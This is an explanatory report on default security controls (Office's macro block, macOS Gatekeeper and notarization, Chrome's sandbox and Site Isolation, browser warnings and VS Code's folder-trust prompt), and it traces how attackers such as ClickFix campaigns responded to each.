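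These percentages are based on fairly small numbers, so one busy group can change them substantially. Computer Weekly reports just under 70 campaigns with VBA macros in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022. Campaigns with XL4 macros, an older type specific to Excel, jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually active. Emotet's activity fell again in April. The 1,675 per cent rise in campaigns with shortcuts is an almost 18-fold increase, but an increase that large usually starts from a very low number.

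Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) covers a longer period, from January 2021 to March 2023. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Proofpoint counted almost 700 campaigns with VBA macros in 2021 and nearly as many with XL4 macros. The total fell by nearly 66 per cent in 2022, coincidentally the same figure as in the earlier study, and macros hardly appeared in the first months of 2023. IBM's X-Force security team saw 93 per cent less spam with malicious Office documents in its own data in 2023 than in 2022.

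No single technique replaced macros. Use of XLL files, a kind of Excel add-in, grew only slightly, although Proofpoint had expected attackers to favour them. From December 2022, several groups tried PDF attachments. According to Proofpoint, attackers who had relied on one routine for years began testing methods, dropping them and copying new ones from each other.

### Did the block cause the change?

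The earlier Proofpoint figures aren't evidence that the block stopped macros in most offices, because they end in June 2022 and the main rollout began on 27 July. Until then, only people with the preview version had the block. Proofpoint's explanation, that attackers responded to the announcements, is plausible because they had months of notice and at least ten of the groups it tracked had started using shortcuts since February.

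But Microsoft also disabled XL4 macros in the same period. It announced the change in October 2021, and according to Wixey, in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, these macros were off by default in its Office subscription by February 2022. Proofpoint's headline figure combines both kinds of macro, so it doesn't show how much each decision contributed. Counted separately, VBA campaigns fell by about two-thirds, though the preview version's users can't account for much of that.

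The later figures are better evidence because they continue for eight months after the main rollout began, the decline lasted, and a second company found a similar one. If attackers had just been trying something new, some of them would probably have returned to a method that had worked for decades. Many of the replacement methods also avoid the check that Microsoft had tightened, which is consistent with the block having caused the decline. However, neither company's figures include a comparison group. The staggered rollout could have provided one, because some businesses received the block almost six months after others. A researcher could have compared how often malicious macros ran on the two groups' computers in the autumn of 2022.

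They also count what attackers sent, not how many people they harmed. As macro campaigns became less common, other kinds increased, and Proofpoint notes that the new methods also led to infections, including ransomware. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a default block can make one method of attack unattractive, but it doesn't establish that fewer computers were infected overall.

### Documents without a mark

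The block meant that one mistaken click in an Office document was no longer so dangerous, so attackers had reason to use other types of file. A shortcut or program inside a disk image can install malware without involving Office, so the rules on macros don't apply to it.

The old macro attack also becomes possible again when a document inside a container doesn't inherit the container's mark, because Office then offers "Enable Content". Some archive programs do copy the mark, so Proofpoint is too broad in describing the loss of the mark as a general property of containers, including ZIP and RAR files.

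Some documents never receive a mark. Microsoft's OneDrive program, which keeps a local copy of cloud files, downloads them without one. Documents that a user opens directly from a SharePoint team site in the desktop version of Word don't get one either. Colleagues therefore don't have to unblock each other's spreadsheets, but an attacker who takes over one colleague's account can put a macro where the block won't apply.

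Protected View also depends on the mark for most downloads, so a missing mark can disable both layers at once, as in the last row of the invented table. Office also uses Protected View for files whose structure fails a validation check and, in current subscription versions, for documents opened from another person's OneDrive. A well-formed document that has lost its mark and sits in an ordinary folder on the user's own disk meets none of these conditions.

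## Downloaded apps on macOS

Like Windows, macOS puts an origin mark on downloads and checks their code signatures. For apps from outside the App Store, Apple also requires the developer to submit each finished version for a malware scan, which Windows doesn't require. Apple can withdraw its approval later. Attackers have got malware past this scan and have used a flaw that made macOS skip the check altogether. Many now avoid the check by asking the user to paste a command into Terminal, the Mac's command-line app.

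### From download to first launch

*How Apple keeps Mac safe from malware*, an overview by Jamf, which makes management and security software for Apple devices, explains that macOS flags downloaded apps by default. The flag is a quarantine attribute, the macOS version of an origin mark. As on Windows, some files arrive without the mark. According to WWDC Notes, a site that summarises sessions from Apple's developer conference, apps that download their own updates usually don't quarantine them unless the app runs in a sandbox.

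When the user opens the app, macOS's Gatekeeper decides whether it may start. According to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*, Gatekeeper verifies that the app comes from an identified developer, that Apple has notarized it (scanned it and found no known malware), and that nobody has altered it since. The identity and integrity checks both rely on a Developer ID signature, a code signature made with a certificate that Apple issues to registered developers.

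If the app passes, Gatekeeper still prompts the user to approve the first launch. This confirmation is meant to catch programs disguised as documents. Someone who thought she was opening an invoice learns that it is a program. She can answer this prompt more sensibly than a folder-trust prompt because she knows whether she meant to open a document or a program.

Gatekeeper also protects against harmful plug-ins that arrive in the same folder as a harmless app. When necessary, it opens the app from a random, read-only location so that the app doesn't automatically load them.

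In macOS Catalina (2019), Apple extended the first-launch check to programs that another program starts directly, without the system's usual launching service. On Windows, a user can still start a marked program from a command shell without a SmartScreen check.

Apps from the App Store also run in a sandbox, which restricts their access to other apps' data. Apple doesn't require sandboxing for apps from elsewhere, so the checks before launch matter more for them.

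### What notarization adds to a signature

A Developer ID signature, like any code signature, doesn't show that anyone but the signer has looked at the contents. For notarization, the developer submits the finished build to Apple, which scans it and issues a ticket if it finds no known malware. Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS* explains that developers typically attach the ticket to the app so that Gatekeeper can verify the app even offline. Each new version needs its own scan and ticket.

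Apple can issue a revocation ticket for a file that turns out to be malicious, including one it never notarized. Macs regularly check for these tickets in the background, and Gatekeeper then blocks the file. Revoking a single file is more precise than revoking a certificate, which also affects the developer's other apps, as ConnectWise's customers found on Windows.

XProtect, the antivirus program built into macOS, catches some of the malware that a scan before release misses. It detects malware by patterns in the code, so it can also find variants with new hashes. If it finds malware, it blocks the program, moves it to the Trash and alerts the user. It can also remove malware that has already run, and a separate component monitors for suspicious behaviour by programs that match no known pattern.

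| Check | What it examines | How Apple responds to new malware |
|---|---|---|
| Developer ID signature | Who signed the app and whether it has changed | Revokes the developer's certificate |
| Notarization | One exact build, scanned for known malware | Issues revocation tickets, which Macs look for very often |
| XProtect | Patterns in software at first launch, after a change and after an update to the patterns | Sends out new patterns, which Macs look for daily by default |

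Apple also checks software it has already notarized against new XProtect patterns. If a pattern reveals malware in a build that Apple had approved, Apple can revoke the ticket or the certificate.

### How Apple made the override harder

Apple told developers in 2019 that users would always have a way to run any software they chose. Since then it has required an override for more apps and made the override take more effort. Before Catalina, a valid Developer ID signature was enough to pass Gatekeeper. Since Catalina, new software has also had to be notarized.

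Users could once get past a refusal in a few seconds. According to iDownloadBlog, they Control-clicked the app, chose Open from the menu, then chose Open again. Apple confirmed in August 2024 that it had removed this shortcut from macOS Sequoia, as MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Makes It Harder to Override Gatekeeper Security* (2024) reported. Users now have to open Privacy & Security in System Settings, click a button, confirm, and enter an administrator's password, but only the first time they run the app. An organisation that manages its employees' Macs can prevent the override completely.

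Users can still take the longer route, but it requires deliberate effort, as with Microsoft's removal of "Enable Content" for Office documents from the internet. Sequoia can also notify security software when someone bypasses Gatekeeper, so a company's administrators can find out and investigate.

The main objections came from people who often run unapproved software for good reasons. Pixel Envy's *MacOS Sequoia Raises the Gatekeeper Walls* predicted that most users wouldn't notice the change but that developers would come to find it a nuisance. Michael Tsai's blog (2024) includes a complaint about a separate bug that made Gatekeeper wrongly treat notarized apps as damaged and refuse to open them. The Control-click shortcut had never helped with that bug. Such errors also matter for security, because a user who has seen Gatekeeper reject a good app has less reason to trust its next warning.

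### Malware that Apple had notarized

Notarization failed publicly in 2020, when researchers found notarized copies of Shlayer, a family of Mac malware. Tripwire, a security company, relays two possible explanations: Apple's scan may have detected Shlayer without anything acting on the result, or it may have been unable to recognise Shlayer at the time. Better detection would help only in the second case.

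ChillyHell went unnoticed for much longer. Saljooki and Zirnhelt (2025), in *ChillyHell*, describe it as a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker lasting remote access. It could open a remote command line, download further programs and try to crack users' passwords. In 2021, Apple notarized the sample they analysed, and a copy had been publicly available on Dropbox since that year. They found the sample only after someone uploaded it to VirusTotal in May 2025, and it was still notarized. Apple then worked with Jamf to revoke the developer certificates quickly.

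Apple can't withdraw its approval until someone identifies the malware, so this power was of no use for about four years. In 2023, the security company Mandiant described ChillyHell in a private report that listed another sample from the same developer account. Mandiant had found the malware family by searching for programs that shared a signing certificate with other malware. A similar search through the builds Apple had notarized might have exposed the 2021 sample two years earlier.

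*From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, December 2025) describes a signed and notarized app that posed as an installer for a chat program. After confirming that the Mac was online, the app downloaded a script from the attackers' server, removed its quarantine attribute and ran it. The script installed MacSync Stealer, malware that steals passwords and other data. Even a better scan might have missed this, because Apple scanned the build it received, while the harmful part arrived later and the attackers could replace it at any time. On VirusTotal, only one antivirus engine flagged some of the samples, while as many as thirteen flagged others.

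The installer window also told users to right-click the app and choose Open, which a notarized app doesn't require. The attackers had presumably kept this text from an earlier, unapproved version. After Jamf reported the developer account, Apple revoked its certificate. Xhaflaire sees the case as part of a broader move towards signed and notarized malware. Individual cases show that malware can pass notarization, but not what share of Mac malware does or how much the scan blocks.

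### A flaw that skipped the check

Gatekeeper can check an app only if macOS recognises it as one. CVE-2021-30657 was a logic flaw that made macOS misclassify certain apps with an unusual internal structure. macOS opened these apps without verifying a signature or notarization and without asking the user to approve the launch, even if the quarantine attribute was set correctly.

Apple fixed the flaw in macOS 11.3 in April 2021, after attackers had already used it. As with the Control Panel flaw on Windows, a better scan would not have helped.

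### Commands that users paste themselves

In a ClickFix attack, a web page persuades the user to run the attacker's command by hand. The page often imitates an "I'm not a robot" test or reports a fake problem, and some versions copy the command to the clipboard automatically. The page then tells the user to open Terminal on a Mac, or one of several similar tools on Windows, paste the text and press Enter.

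Other pages look like ordinary technical help. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) describes a fake help page that shows the reader how to open Terminal, provides a button for copying the command and explains what the command supposedly does. Its author tried the attack on a virtual Mac, and the attacker's scripts ended up in his home folder. A variant from late January, disguised as a blog post, appeared among sponsored search results and copied the contents of his Documents folder. According to iDNES.cz's *Tři čtvrtiny útoků na Macy v Česku a na Slovensku*, some attackers publish their instructions on the real sites of AI companies, in the areas where users of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Microsoft's assistants can share pages. The address bar then shows the site of a company the user knows.

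The app-launch checks have little to examine in such an attack. Terminal is part of macOS, so Gatekeeper does not block it. The command is text and has no quarantine attribute, signature or notarization ticket. *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* (Xhaflaire, 2026) analyses a related attack in which the first command ran a downloaded script in memory. That script fetched the malware and removed its extended attributes, the labels that include the quarantine attribute, before starting it.

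XProtect may still help, because macOS by default checks all software for known malicious content when it first opens, however it arrived. That includes a program the command downloads, though the check can only recognise malware for which Apple already has a pattern. A script that runs only in memory leaves less for such a check to scan.

ClickFix also appeals to attackers because it doesn't require a signing certificate. Infobae's *ClickFix se expande entre usuarios de Windows y Mac* (2026) describes an investigation by the security company BlueVoyant into a group that had spread fake Microsoft Teams installers on Windows, signed with fraudulently obtained certificates. Microsoft dismantled the infrastructure of the group's supplier in May 2026, and BlueVoyant is highly confident that this led the group to adopt ClickFix. The change also expanded the group's potential victims from people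 looking for Teams to anyone who visited a compromised website.

An attack that begins with a single line of text can do severe damage. SC Media's *New macOS stealer uses social engineering and coercion* (2026) summarises research by the security company Group-IB on ClickLock Stealer, which had at least 100 victims in 33 countries within about two months. The malware displays a fake password dialog. If the user cancels, it keeps closing the Finder, the Dock and browsers for up to 83 hours to wear the user down, and it also suppresses Gatekeeper's warnings.

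### How common these attacks are

Palmer (2026), in *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique*, reports that the security company ReliaQuest ranked ClickFix as the leading way of delivering malware by June 2026. ESET, another security company, detected 108 per cent more fake robot tests in the first half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. According to iDNES.cz, the number was still below the record wave of 2025, so the rise is partly a recovery from a dip. ESET notes that it mostly detects the fake page, the first stage of the attack. Its count therefore misses some attempts and includes pages whose visitors never pasted anything.

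Atomic Stealer, which attackers often spread through pasted commands, made up 78 per cent of the Mac attacks that ESET caught in Czechia and Slovakia, but only about 9 per cent of its Mac detections worldwide. Neither figure measures how common ClickFix is, because the same malware can arrive in different ways, as MacSync did.

Microsoft's 2025 annual report called ClickFix the most common way into a victim's systems, according to SC Media. The October 2026 edition still lists it among the techniques that work well against people (Microsoft, 2026). But Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026) reports that social engineering fell from 15 to 7 per cent of incidents, while phishing rose from 7 to 23 per cent. Phishing is normally a kind of social engineering, so Microsoft must have counted the two separately, and it isn't clear which category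 includes a pasted command. Given these figures, ClickFix may not be the most common attack overall, though it is common enough that Apple changed Terminal because of it.

### Apple's alerts in Terminal

macOS 26.4, released in March 2026, added an alert titled "Possible malware, Paste blocked" (MacRumors, *macOS 26.4 Introduces New Security Feature for Terminal Commands*, 2026). According to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, the alert appears when someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal pastes a command copied from somewhere like a website, chat agent, email or messaging app. The user can still click "Paste Anyway".

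This is another confirmation prompt, though better designed than most. It appears rarely, at the moment of danger, and describes the kind of scam the user is probably facing. The protection still depends on her answer, and a scammer who used a web page to persuade her to open Terminal can use the same page to urge her to click the button.

macOS shows a separate alert when it finds known malware in a pasted command or a script. Apple describes no "Paste Anyway" button for this alert. Users can report an error if a command was blocked because a website was wrongly listed as deceptive, so the check evidently covers the addresses a command contacts.

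Xhaflaire describes the new feature as a scan of pasted commands. That fits the known-malware alert, but Apple's description of the milder alert mentions only how often the user opens Terminal and where she copied the text. Wardle (2026), in *No Paste for You!*, analysed the mechanism and found it inside XProtect. When someone pastes text, XProtect receives the text and the names of the source and destination apps. Apple doesn't let other companies' security tools receive this information. Wardle's free tool, BlockBlock, had offered protection against ClickFix a month earlier, but it has to watch for the paste keyboard shortcut, which he considers less satisfactory.

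Attackers soon used a route that avoided Terminal. On 8 April 2026, about two weeks after the alert arrived, Xhaflaire described a fake Apple page that offered to free up disk space. Its button opened Script Editor, another app that comes with macOS, with the attacker's script already filled in. The browser first asked whether to open Script Editor, and macOS 26.4 added a warning that the script came from an unidentified developer. A user who accepted both and ran the script installed Atomic Stealer. Attackers had used Script Editor long before 2026, so the timing alone doesn't prove that they were responding to Apple's change. They also kept using Terminal, where ClickLock's victims pasted a command that summer to start the attack.

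The milder alert is also not shown to people who use Terminal regularly, which includes most developers. They routinely copy installation commands from project pages, and would soon click through a warning that appeared each time. Apple protects them from pasted commands mainly by recognising malware it already knows.

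## Web pages in the browser sandbox

Opening a web page usually means running programs written by strangers, which the browser starts as soon as they arrive, without asking the user. If it asked, the question would appear at almost every click, and the user would know even less about the page than about a program she had chosen to download. Browser makers therefore had to assume that hostile pages would run, and to limit what those pages could do. Their sandbox applies to every page and doesn't depend on an origin mark or a correct answer from the user, which makes the browser the strongest of the older cases.

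Google built Chrome this way from its first release in 2008, basing it on the open-source project Chromium. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis assume an attacker who owns a web address that no blocklist contains yet, with a valid certificate, for about $5. The attacker can also attract visitors; in an earlier study, the researchers had drawn a quarter of a million people to a site for about $50. Finally, the attacker knows an unpatched flaw that lets him run any code inside the browser. The design therefore assumes that the user has already visited a malicious page and that the browser's code has already failed. Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) defends the second assumption on the grounds that perfect code is almost impossible in a project of this size, and that a browser spends most of its time processing untrusted data.

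### Two kinds of process

Most browsers before Chrome ran as a single program with all the user's rights. A bug in the image decoder could let an attacker read the user's documents or install malware. Chrome divides the work among processes, which are running programs whose memory the operating system keeps apart.

Chrome's browser process has the user's normal rights. It draws the window and the address bar, stores cookies and passwords, and handles files and the network. Renderer processes turn a page's code, text and images into the picture the user sees. That work is complicated, and most of it is interpreting data supplied by strangers, so Chrome gives renderers very few rights.

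In the original Windows version, each renderer ran with a restricted security token, the credential that Windows checks when a program tries to open a file or another protected resource. The token failed almost every check. Chrome also put renderers on a separate, invisible desktop, where they couldn't monitor what the user typed into other programs, and limited their ability to start new processes or use the clipboard.

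The division of work between the browser process and the renderer applies even to the icon a site can supply to appear beside its name. The browser process downloads the icon but doesn't decode it, because a specially made image might exploit a flaw in the decoder. It sends the file to a renderer, which decodes it and returns a plain grid of pixels for the browser process to copy to the screen.

The sandbox relied on Windows to enforce its restrictions, which Windows couldn't always do. FAT32, a file system used on USB sticks, stores neither the Mark of the Web nor access permissions, so a compromised renderer could read and change everything on a FAT32 stick. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox by default because existing sites relied on the plug-ins having full access to the computer.

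### How a page gets a file

A sandboxed renderer can't open files, but the user still needs to attach photos to emails. When she clicks the upload button, the browser process displays the file picker. It records her choice as permission for that renderer to upload that file. A compromised renderer can't name another file and have the browser process send it.

This design replaces a separate confirmation prompt with an action the user wanted to take anyway. She doesn't have to judge whether the site is trustworthy in general, and choosing one holiday photo doesn't expose her tax return. The permission was slightly broader than necessary because it covered uploads to any site and lasted until that renderer closed.

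The browser process handles other requests in a similar way:

| What the page needs | What the browser process does |
|---|---|
| To save a download | Puts it in the download folder and refuses certain dangerous file names |
| To fetch something from the web | Fetches it, but refuses most renderers' requests for files on the user's own disk |
| To receive typing | Passes on keystrokes only while the page has the user's focus |
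| To display something | Copies the renderer's picture into the page area of the window |

Chromium's *Site Isolation* documentation still describes the sandbox as protection for local resources such as files and devices. Chrome has kept some permission prompts, such as those for the camera and microphone, but most pages need nothing from the computer except space to display their content. A strict sandbox is much less practical for a coding agent, whose job is to change the user's own files.

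### How many flaws the first design covered

To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues examined 129 vulnerabilities that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in the year to July 2008. They worked out which part of Chrome would have contained each flaw, and placed 87 of them in the renderer.

Of the 129 flaws, 54 let an attacker run arbitrary code. Of these, 38 (70.4 per cent) would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox would have limited the damage. Another 11 would have been in the browser process, and the researchers couldn't classify the remaining five. In eight of the 11, the browser had failed to check data properly before passing it to the operating system. More sandboxing would hardly have helped with those eight, because some part of the browser eventually has to pass data to the operating system.

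These figures count past flaws in other browsers, so they only approximate the protection that Chrome's users received. A single entry for Firefox could also stand for 20 or 30 separate bugs. But the researchers also got an unplanned test of the sandbox when, after building it, they discovered that Chrome's code for XML, a common data format, let a page request content it shouldn't have been able to read. The browser process blocked their test page's request for a file on the user's disk but fetched the content it requested from another website.

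The second result was a known gap in the protection between websites. In 2008 the browser process treated a renderer as acting for the whole web and relied on it to keep websites apart. An attacker who took over a renderer couldn't read the user's documents, but could obtain her cookies for every site and the passwords stored in the browser. For someone who keeps her email and bank account online, that may be worse than losing the files on her disk.

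### A separate process for each site

Browsers use the same-origin policy to stop a script on one site from reading another site's pages. At first, Chrome's renderers enforced this policy themselves. If a hostile page embedded a frame from the user's bank, the browser would load both into one renderer, and a flaw in that renderer could expose the bank's data.

Site Isolation gives the bank's frame its own process. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how the browser process works out which site each document comes from and locks each renderer to one site. If a renderer locked to the attacker's site requests the bank's cookies, the browser process denies the request, regardless of which site the renderer reports. The browser process can also shut the renderer down, because a properly working renderer would never send such a request.

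Google had begun work on Site Isolation because of flaws in renderers, but the discovery of Spectre and Meltdown made it urgent. Modern processors carry out some instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them, which leaves traces that other code can measure. In Spectre attacks, a script uses these traces to read memory it is not allowed to access. The attacks do not depend on a bug in the browser, so changing Chrome's code could not remove their cause. Site Isolation instead moves other sites' data out of the process where the script runs.

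Separate processes alone don't achieve this, because pages are allowed to load material from other sites. A hostile page could request the user's account data as though it were an image. The image would fail to display, but the data would already be in the renderer's memory. Chrome therefore filters responses before they reach the renderer and withholds web pages and data files that another site has no reason to receive. Many servers label their files wrongly, so the filter also examines the start of a file to check its type. With this check, Chrome blocks less than 1 per cent of responses. Using the labels alone would have blocked 20 per cent, including many scripts that pages need.

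Site Isolation took five years and required changing or adding about 450,000 lines of code. In October 2018, Google compared Windows users with and without it over two weeks. The median number of renderers rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each was smaller, and total memory use increased by 9 to 13 per cent. Pages took at most 2.25 per cent longer to show their first content. Going back or forward to a page slowed more, with times at the faster end of the range rising 28 per cent, from 177 to 227 milliseconds. Google accepted these drawbacks partly because the alternatives were worse. Changes to the JavaScript compiler, for example, slowed some work by up to 15 per cent and still couldn't stop every variant of Spectre.

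Reis and colleagues also found 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that had let one site read another's documents. Site Isolation protects against this class of bug, with certain exceptions. Chrome received nine such reports in the six months before Site Isolation's release and two in the six months after, both of which the new design already made harmless. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence on their own, but they are consistent with Site Isolation being effective.

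Some of the exceptions exist to keep existing pages working. Chrome separates pages by site, so two addresses on the same domain can still share a process. Images and videos from other sites still enter the renderer, and 14 of the reported bugs let attackers steal them. The design also relies on the operating system and the processor to keep processes apart.

Chrome has used site isolation for all sites on desktop computers since version 67, and for sites that users log in to on Android since version 77, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. Phones have less memory to spare, so Google protected the accounts that attackers would most want. Mozilla began work on its own version for Firefox in 2018 and started rolling it out in 2021 (The Hacker News, 2021).

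### Warnings that remain

No sandbox can stop a user from typing her password into a convincing copy of her bank's website. She may also download a harmful program, which runs outside the sandbox, where only the operating system's checks apply. Browsers still use warnings for these dangers.

One source of these warnings is Safe Browsing, Google's reputation check for web addresses. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes how Chrome and Firefox used it at the time. The browser regularly downloaded a list of suspicious addresses. If the user tried to visit one, the browser checked with Google that the address was still listed, then covered the page with a warning. Chrome and Internet Explorer also warned users who were downloading malicious programs. According to a Microsoft employee, fewer than 5 per cent of people ignored Internet Explorer's warning.

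By contrast, a browser shows a certificate warning, which the study calls an SSL warning, when it can't verify that it has reached the right server. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but far more often the site's operator has let a certificate expire or set it up wrongly, and the browser usually can't tell an attack from a mistake.

Akhawe and Felt measured how people responded to all these full-page warnings in ordinary use. They recorded 25,405,944 warnings shown to people who shared usage data with Google or Mozilla, mostly in May and June 2013. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the page.

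| Warning | Click-through in Firefox | Click-through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cells, most people heeded the warning. Earlier laboratory studies had found much higher click-through rates, partly because they tested older warning designs. In one of those studies, more than 40 per cent of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

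The field study also has weaknesses. Its participants volunteered their data, and the researchers couldn't see which sites they visited. Chrome supplied more than 23 million of the displays, while the Firefox certificate figure is based on about 11,000, from users of test versions.

### Why the rates differed

Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once whether to dismiss a warning, and that further clicks then make little difference. Dismissing a certificate warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome, and 84 per cent of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks made the third. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome's users clicked through more often. The extra clicks therefore probably don't explain Firefox's lower click-through rate for certificate warnings.

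Part of the gap came from which warnings each browser counted. Chrome didn't let users bypass certificate errors on some important sites, such as Google, PayPal and Twitter. Firefox mostly let them, so its figures included more warnings on sites where people may be careful. The researchers estimated that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

Firefox also remembered exceptions, so it did not repeat a warning once a user had clicked through it. Suppose a user comes across two sites with bad certificates, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. Firefox shows her two warnings and records a click-through rate of 50 per cent, while Chrome shows her ten and records 90 per cent for the same behaviour. Chrome also gives her more practice at dismissing warnings.

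When a respectable page loaded something from an address listed for malware, such as an infected advertisement, Firefox silently blocked the advertisement, whereas Chrome replaced the entire page with a warning. People may have disbelieved Chrome's warning because they knew the site. Firefox's approach seems better where possible, because it removes the danger without asking the user anything.

The results are also consistent with warning fatigue. People clicked through 81.8 per cent of Chrome's warnings about unrecognised certificate issuers, the most common certificate error, and 57.4 per cent of its warnings about expired certificates, which appeared less than a third as often. They also dismissed the issuer warnings faster. Safe Browsing's warnings were almost always correct, which may be one reason people took them more seriously.

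Technically skilled users weren't reliably more likely to heed browser warnings. Linux users of Firefox clicked through 34.8 per cent of phishing warnings, against 8.9 per cent for Windows users, although Linux offers no special protection against a fake login page. Users of Chrome's daily test version clicked through 54.8 per cent of malware warnings. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and the researchers only assumed that these groups were more skilled. Still, the results give little support to the idea that developers can do without protections that ordinary users need.

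Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning so that its appearance promoted the safe choice, whereas a folder-trust prompt that preselects "yes" does the opposite. In a field experiment, the new design increased the share of people who heeded the warning by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released it in Chrome 37, that share rose from 37 to 62 per cent. Users still proceeded past 38 per cent of the warnings, and the increase doesn't show that people understood the danger any better.

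### A way out of the sandbox

An attacker who takes over a renderer gains little access to the computer and normally needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox, though attackers sometimes have both flaws.

In mid-March 2025, the security company Kaspersky detected a wave of infections among Chrome users. According to its report, *Operation ForumTroll exploits zero-days in Google Chrome* (Securelist, 2025), each infection began immediately after the victim clicked a link in an email, with no further action needed. The emails were personal invitations to a forum called the Primakov Readings, and Kaspersky lists the targets as media outlets, educational institutions and government organisations in Russia. After the attackers withdrew the exploit, most of the links led to the forum's real website. Because the attackers made each link for one person and soon disabled it, a list of bad addresses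 offers little protection against this kind of attack.

The attack used at least two flaws. Kaspersky never obtained the exploit for the first, which apparently let the attackers run code in the browser. The second, CVE-2025-2783, let that code escape the sandbox. RPTU's *Zero-day security vulnerability in Chrome* explains that the second flaw was in Mojo, the part of Chrome that carries messages between processes. Under certain conditions on Windows, Chrome supplied the wrong handle, a reference that gives a process access to a resource, so the process could use a resource that the sandbox should have blocked.

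Kaspersky (2025) called the cause a logical error and wrote that the attackers bypassed the sandbox "as if it didn't even exist", without needing to do anything obviously forbidden. The renderer's restrictions were in place, but a sandboxed program still has to communicate with a more privileged one, and a mistake in how they communicate can give it the access that the restrictions deny. In this respect, the flaw resembles those that Barth and colleagues expected to remain even with more sandboxing.

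Google released a fix on 25 March. The Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, NCSC (2025), passed on Google's assessment that the abuse was limited and targeted. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Chrome Sandbox Escape Zero-Day Caught by Kaspersky* described an apparent espionage campaign with state backing, and HKU's *Chrome Zero-Day Exploited to Deliver Italian Memento Labs’ LeetAgent Spyware* linked it to a commercial spyware maker. Needing two flaws thus seems to make such attacks more expensive and confine them to selected victims, although we can't tell from one campaign how many others went unnoticed.

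### Exploited flaws in 2026

On 9 November 2026, Google fixed CVE-2026-125350, a Chrome flaw that attackers were already using. It was the eighth such flaw patched that year, according to *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026). Google's release log does not include this count, as *Google corrigió una falla de Chrome que ya usaban atacantes* (Infobae, 2026) points out. *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) puts the total for 2025 at eight as well.

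The eight exploited flaws did not necessarily each let an attacker escape the sandbox. The November flaw was in a 27-year-old library that converts XML documents into web pages, and Information Age's *Melbourne researcher discovers Chrome bug in 27yo code* (2026) explains that an attacker's code would run inside the sandbox. The attacker would generally need another flaw to install malware, but might still read or change data available to the compromised process, so Site Isolation matters even when the sandbox holds. Google had announced in October 2025 that it would stop supporting the library because such old and complex code is prone to memory errors. It ended support on 17 November, eight days after the fix.

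A flaw that Google fixed on 23 November was potentially more serious. Variations, the component that switches Chrome's experimental features on and off using settings from Google's servers, didn't check some of its data properly. According to Clubic's *Google corrige une rare faille critique dans Chrome* (2026), a specially made web page could use the flaw to run code outside the sandbox. Google hasn't published the exact conditions, so it isn't clear whether an attacker would need a second flaw. Google found the problem itself in late August, almost three months before the fix, and knew of no attacks.

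The next update, on 1 December, fixed 229 vulnerabilities, 21 of them critical, and Google reported no attacks that used them. PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws* (2026) attributes the high number partly to researchers using AI to find bugs, and rightly cautions that a longer list may reflect better searching and doesn't necessarily mean the code has become worse.

A security fix protects a user only once her browser is running it. Early in Chrome's history, Reis, Barth and Pizano noted in *Browser Security* that many people kept using vulnerable versions after a fix was available. Chrome now usually downloads updates automatically, but Google distributes them over days or weeks, and the old version keeps running until the user restarts the browser.

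## Folder-trust prompts in code editors and coding agents

A code editor can't confine a project as tightly as a browser confines a page, because developers want the project's tools to work on their files. Microsoft added a folder-trust prompt to Visual Studio Code (VS Code) in 2021, and coding agents later adopted similar prompts. VS Code no longer shows the prompt at startup and instead opens unfamiliar folders with risky features off, but most agents still show a prompt first.

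### Why opening a folder can run code

A software project contains instructions for tools as well as source code. One file may name a task that the editor should run before it starts the program, and another may choose the linter, a tool that checks code for mistakes and style. *Workspace Trust*, which Dias (2021) wrote for the VS Code team, explains that a small edit can make the editor load a linter from the project's own folder instead of the one the developer installed. This saves time and keeps a team's code consistent, but a malicious project can supply any program as the "linter".

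Before 2021, VS Code and its extensions showed a separate prompt for each danger. The extension for ESLint, a popular linter, had its own dialog because it ran as soon as a project loaded. The Jupyter extension, which opens notebooks that mix text and code, separately warned about embedded scripts. Users had to answer several slightly different questions about one project, and Microsoft kept adding prompts as people reported new routes of attack. Version 1.57 replaced these prompts with a single one asking whether the user trusted whoever wrote the files in the folder.

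Microsoft had first tried a less intrusive design. The editor opened new folders with risky features off, showed a small icon, and asked for trust only when a feature needed it. In tests, people overlooked the icon and ignored the notification. They thought they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it. Microsoft therefore asked the question at the start, in a dialog that users had to answer before continuing. It also let users trust the parent folder and everything under it, so that the dialog would appear less often.

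Dias says VS Code asks the user because it can't tell whether code is malicious or where it came from, while the user knows its source. The claim about origin is only partly true, since Microsoft's other editor, Visual Studio, can use the origin mark. Also, a user who remembers where she found a project may know nothing about its authors.

### What Restricted Mode turns off

If the user doesn't trust a folder, VS Code keeps it in Restricted Mode. She can still read and edit every file. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* lists what she loses until she trusts the folder:

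| Feature | What Restricted Mode does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and debugging | Asks for trust before running them | The project can choose the commands |
| Terminal | Blocks it by default | Command shells can run files from the folder when they start |
| Project settings | Ignores the risky ones | Some name a program to run |
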